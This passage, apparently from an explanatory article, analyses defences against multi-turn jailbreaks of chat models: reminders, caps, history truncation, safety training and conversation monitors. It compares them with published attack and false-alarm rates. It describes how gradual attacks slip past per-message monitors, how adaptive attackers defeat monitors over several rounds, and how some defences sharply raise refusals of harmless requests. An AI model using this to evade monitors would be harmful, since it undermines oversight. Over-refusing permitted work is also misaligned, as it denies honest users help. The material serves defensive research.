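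Even a fixed delay can be useful when conversations are short. In Anthropic's self-harm tests, for example, the claude.ai system prompt raised the pass rate considerably. Instructions may also help by describing what a good reply looks like, an effect the mixture theory does not include.

### A reminder at every turn

Now suppose the shop's software adds a one-sentence reminder after every customer message, and each reminder subtracts another 3. A two-sentence message adds 4, while the reminder and the refusal together subtract 6. The customer loses 2 per turn and needs more than three sentences per message to make progress. In the formula for the per-message floor, the reminder counts as part of the reply:

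(β′/β)(|a| + |r|) + 1,

where |r| is its length. With the paper's estimates and two-sentence replies, a one-sentence reminder raises the floor from 4 to 5.5 sentences.

This works only if every copy stays in the history. If the software keeps a single copy and moves it to the end each time, the reminder lowers the log-odds by 3 in total, however many replies there are, so the customer needs ten messages instead of seven. The effects of identical copies may not add up either, because once the same reminder has appeared a few times, both writers would expect it again, and a sentence that both expect is no evidence for either. According to the theory, reminders should therefore work better if their wording varies. Real models may respond differently, since they seem to give recent text more weight than the theory does.

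*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related defence called SAGE, which prompts a model to judge each request before answering it. SAGE was applied separately at every turn against X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack. The attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 17.5% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 100% to 86.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Both models also refused many more of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are written to resemble dangerous ones. Refusals rose from 16.0% to 99.6% on Llama and from 9.6% to 61.2% on Qwen.

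### Shorter messages, fewer turns, less history

A cap on message length reduces the evidence a customer can add per turn. In the shop example, a one-sentence cap prevents progress, but a two-sentence cap doesn't. A cap also restricts honest customers more than attackers, because an attacker can look for sentences that carry unusually strong evidence, while someone describing a faulty kettle has to use ordinary ones.

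A cap on turns limits how long small gains can add up. With two-sentence messages, a five-turn cap holds the rude writer's weight at 0.75 instead of 0.96. But the customer still has a 93% chance of getting at least one rude reply within those five turns. A three-turn cap reduces this to 41%, but a second chat raises it to 66%.

Real attacks can also be short. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated attack that builds up gradually against Llama 3.1 8B. The attack's 149 confirmed successes took a mean of 3.1 user messages and a median of three, so a five-turn cap would still have allowed most of them. *SafeMT* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that process images as well as text, does offer some support for turn caps. Across 17 models, the risk of a successful attack rose with the number of turns, although longer dialogues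 may also give the attacker more attempts.

Shortening the history removes both the customer's messages and the assistant's refusals, so it helps whichever side was losing. If the software keeps only the last two complete turns, the customer with two-sentence messages can raise the weight to at most 0.29, and the assistant's expected score never falls below 0.41. By Wolf and colleagues' definition, the customer can't misalign the assistant this way, but each further message still has a 29% chance of getting a rude reply.

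For the customer who sent one-sentence messages, the refusals were the main obstacle. With the full history, the chance of ever getting a rude reply was about 1.2%. If the software discards the history after each turn, each message has a separate 0.7% chance of getting a rude reply, so the chance of at least one over 100 messages is 52%.

A summary replaces the evidence in the old messages with its own. A line such as "the customer asked for insults and the assistant declined" may favour P₊ as strongly as the refusals it replaces, but a summary that mentions only the customer's requests could favour P₋. The theory can't predict the effect without the summary's text. The most extreme way to shorten the history is to remove it altogether, and in the experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, an attack still achieved most of its goals when this was done. Removing the history would also force an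 honest customer to repeat the order number in every message.

### Does training lower α or break the mixture?

Training that lowers α moves the S-curve of misbehaviour to the right, but a user with enough text still reaches the top. Training can also give the model a fixed chance of returning to good behaviour after any history. This lowers the top of the curve, and more text doesn't raise it again. The second change breaks the theorem's mixture premise, as in the earlier example of an assistant that keeps returning to politeness.

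*Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a well-aligned model should be about as likely to answer a harmful request safely when the prompt gives it a persona as when it doesn't. If this held for every possible conversation history, no conversation could misalign the model on those requests.

The training has an attacking side, which searches for personas that make the model comply, and a defending side with three objectives. The first teaches the model to prefer safe replies over harmful ones, and the second preserves its ability to do ordinary tasks. The third, called persona-invariant consistency, trains the model to match its reply probabilities when a persona is present to a fixed target, the probabilities it gives without one.

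| Model | Attack success before training | With the first two objectives | With all three | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 9.9% | 5.4% | 5.4% → 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 12.8% → 17.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first two objectives, which are standard methods applied to examples with personas. The consistency objective removes about half of the remaining attacks on Qwen and over a quarter on Llama. However, refusals of harmless requests rise by four to five points.

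These results don't show whether the training lowered α or broke the premise. Li, Wen and colleagues tested persona prompts, not conversations in which the evidence grows turn by turn, so there is no curve whose top we could measure. They also evolved the test personas separately, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so a new search against the trained models might find personas that work better. The remaining success rates of about 5% are averages, and on one of the seven test collections the rate was still 17.6% for Qwen and 13.3% for Llama.

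Another defence is to train the model on whole conversations, and *TRACE* (2026) names SafeMTData as one collection used for this. In the theory's terms, a model trained on many gradual build-ups that end in a refusal should treat a similar build-up as weaker evidence for P₋. That would lower β for the kinds of conversation in the training data but not for others.

The method in *TRACE* uses only pairs of good and bad replies to single requests. It contrasts the aligned model with a copy whose ability to refuse has been removed, which roughly stands in for P₋. *TRACE* then tests the result against multi-turn attacks. The paper also describes an earlier method, DOOR, which trains a model to refuse even after a reply has started harmfully. Of these methods, DOOR most directly teaches a model to return to good behaviour, which would make the premise false if this training carries over to long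 histories.

### Choosing among several replies

An operator can also draw n replies and send the best one. By Theorem 4, this adds only (log n)/β sentences to the single-prompt length in Theorem 1 if the scorer is perfect.

If each reply comes from P₊ with probability 1 − w, the chance that at least one of n replies does is at most n(1 − w). The user therefore has to make 1 − w about n times smaller. Each further sentence shrinks it by a factor of e^β, so the number of extra sentences grows with the logarithm of n, while the computation the operator needs grows in proportion to n.

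The log n result holds only if P₋ almost never writes a good sentence, which Theorem 1's conditions don't require. They limit only the average score of P₋, so P₋ may still write a polite sentence now and then. For example, the rude writer who refused about 5% of the time would refuse at least once in 100 draws with a probability of 99.4%, whatever the prompt. When P₋ sometimes writes good sentences, choosing the best reply can be a much stronger defence than Theorem 4 suggests.

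Choosing between several replies also keeps bad ones out of the conversation history. When a customer who writes one-sentence messages sends the first one, the assistant has a 5.4% chance of partly complying. If the operator generates two replies and picks a refusal when there is one, the chance that both partly comply is 0.3%.

However, a scorer that prefers refusals also means more refusals for honest customers. If the assistant wrongly refuses a harmless request 2% of the time, at least one of ten draws will be a refusal 18% of the time, and this scorer would select it.

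### Checking one message or the whole conversation

A monitor is a separate program that decides whether a conversation may continue. The theorems don't predict how often it will succeed, but the log-odds equation shows that a monitor checking one message at a time may miss a gradual shift, because each message adds one term to the sum and no single term has to be large. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review, calling checks limited to one turn "structurally insufficient".

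Ma and colleagues' own monitor, THRD, gives the current message a risk score R from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the earlier conversation shows harmful intent and whether the model's last reply may have helped. If H is the combined size of these two warnings, the total score is

R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H,

with a further penalty if the score has risen for several turns. The history has its full effect when the current message looks harmless, and none when the message already has the highest risk score. Above 2.0 the model answers under safety constraints, and above 3.5 it refuses.

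| Target and attack | No defence | PROACT, one message at a time | THRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, X-Teaming | 100% | 63.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tempest | 84.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming | 86.7% | 47.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, Tempest | 84.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

In tests on HarmBench goals, PROACT, a defence for single messages, kept Tempest's success rate almost as low as THRD did, but X-Teaming succeeded much more often against PROACT than against THRD. Whether a check needs the conversation history therefore depends on the attack. When Ma and colleagues removed THRD's checks on the history and the last reply, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 33.3%. With all its checks in place, THRD refused the opening message in only 18% of attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama. Its first refusal came most often at the second message.

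THRD raised refusals on XSTest by 2.8 points on both models and added about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama. THRD also refuses everything else in a conversation after one refusal, and XSTest doesn't measure the effect of this rule because it consists of single questions. If a monitor wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, 18% of honest customers would be locked out within 20 messages. An operator could drop the rule with fairly little loss of protection, since X-Teaming's success rate on Llama was still only 5.2% without it.

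A monitor trained for the task can be much faster than one that prompts a large model several times per turn. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built a trained monitor at the security company Zscaler. It encodes each message separately, then compares the encodings and refers back to individual words where needed. They trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on another 14,038.

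| Monitor | Attacks detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, two of three checks agree | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, any of three checks | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Hu and colleagues' monitor | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The model in the first row, which used a four-message window, did hardly better when it read the whole conversation and used a majority vote. A monitor needs to be able to interpret the history as well as have access to it. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues kept their message encoder but simply averaged the encodings, and detection fell from 92% to 76%. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) also cites an analysis concluding that averaging the risk of each turn is insufficient. The paper's own design keeps several checks separate and blocks if any of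 them flags a problem. The two full-conversation Llama rows show that such a rule finds more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

Even a 2.8% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Attacks made up 42% of the test set, but suppose they make up one in 1,000 real conversations. In a million conversations, the monitor would catch 921 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 28,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

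### When harmless conversations are realistic

False-alarm rates also depend heavily on which harmless conversations the testers choose. Sheta and colleagues show this with GradSafe, a detector of unsafe prompts. GradSafe calculates the gradient for a short agreeing reply to a prompt, which is the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then compares this gradient with the typical direction for unsafe prompts.

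Sheta and colleagues applied the detector GradSafe to the 537 successful human conversations from 2024. Their main measure is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GradSafe scored 0.98 against harmless conversations written by a language model, but only 0.76 against 2,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. A threshold that flagged 9% of the model-written chats flagged 91% of the real ones.

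| Test against real chats | One message at a time | Three messages | All user messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Automated gradual attack, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On Llama, more context made the detector worse. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless text dilutes the signal from the few messages that reveal the attacker's aim. But more context made the detector better on Qwen, so this explanation doesn't hold for every model. The detector scored the gradual attack no higher than ordinary chats, although nobody had designed the attack to avoid it.

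These results don't contradict those for THRD, because GradSafe takes only the user's messages as input, merged into one text, and the harmful content often appears in the model's replies.

### Stopping the reply that completes the harm

A monitor can check the model's next reply before the user sees it. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one called TurnGate, described in *One Turn Too Late*, to find the first reply that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. The timing matters because the user already has the information if TurnGate blocks after that reply, and blocking too early interrupts people who may have a good reason to ask.

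The researchers generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless ones use similar technical language, so they are hard to tell apart from the harmful ones. The results below come from a held-out part of this collection.

| Monitor | Harmful conversations missed | Blocked too early | Harmless conversations blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
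| GPT-5.2, sees replies | 78.7% | 7.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, sees only user messages | 41.2% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Small model trained with one label per conversation | 8.9% | 62.9% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 16.6% |

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to see the model's replies, but GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it could see them. It also blocked fewer harmless conversations, so seeing the replies may mainly have made it less cautious. Training with labels for individual turns seems to matter more than showing the monitor the replies. The model trained on whole-conversation labels missed fewer attacks than TurnGate, but only because it blocked far more often and earlier.

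TurnGate's accuracy also depended on the subject it was trained on. It missed 50% of harmful cybersecurity conversations after training only on chemistry, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity.

A block can also affect later turns. If the software replaces a partly compliant reply in the history with the refusal, the shop's log-odds fall by 3 instead of rising by 3. TurnGate can make this replacement, although in Shen and colleagues' formal setting a block ends the conversation. THRD's reply check can't, because it judges a reply only after the user has received it, and then raises the risk score for the next turn.

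### Attackers who adapt, and several linked conversations

The tests of THRD and of Hu and colleagues' monitor used attacks that were not optimised against either monitor. Shen and colleagues let an automated attacker interact with the model and TurnGate together. When TurnGate blocked a reply, the attacker went back and tried another route, and it had five attempts in each round.

Against TurnGate, the attacker succeeded on 26% of its goals after one round and just under 68% after five. Against one of the strongest alternative monitors, it succeeded on about 77% after five rounds. If each round had been an independent 26% chance, the success rate after five would have been 78%. TurnGate therefore makes each round harder, but its protection against a persistent attacker depends on how many rounds the operator allows. Gray Swan's test of Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards showed that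 a deployed service can do much better in a narrow area.

An operator who checks each conversation separately can't count repeated attempts across new conversations. Li and colleagues add that an attacker can divide one aim among several conversations, which the operator can detect only by checking them together. The mixture theory doesn't cover this case, because each conversation starts again from α and the harm comes from what the attacker combines afterwards.

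To detect either pattern, an operator has to store conversations and link them to a person, which reduces privacy, and an attacker can still split the record across several accounts. The operator also can't act on a single alarm, because at a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, 94% of honest users would trigger at least one in 100 conversations. If the alarms were independent, fewer than one honest user in 1,000 would trigger ten. In practice, false alarms would fall mostly on people such as chemistry students and security engineers, whose ordinary questions resemble the harmless conversations that TurnGate blocked 16.6% of the time.
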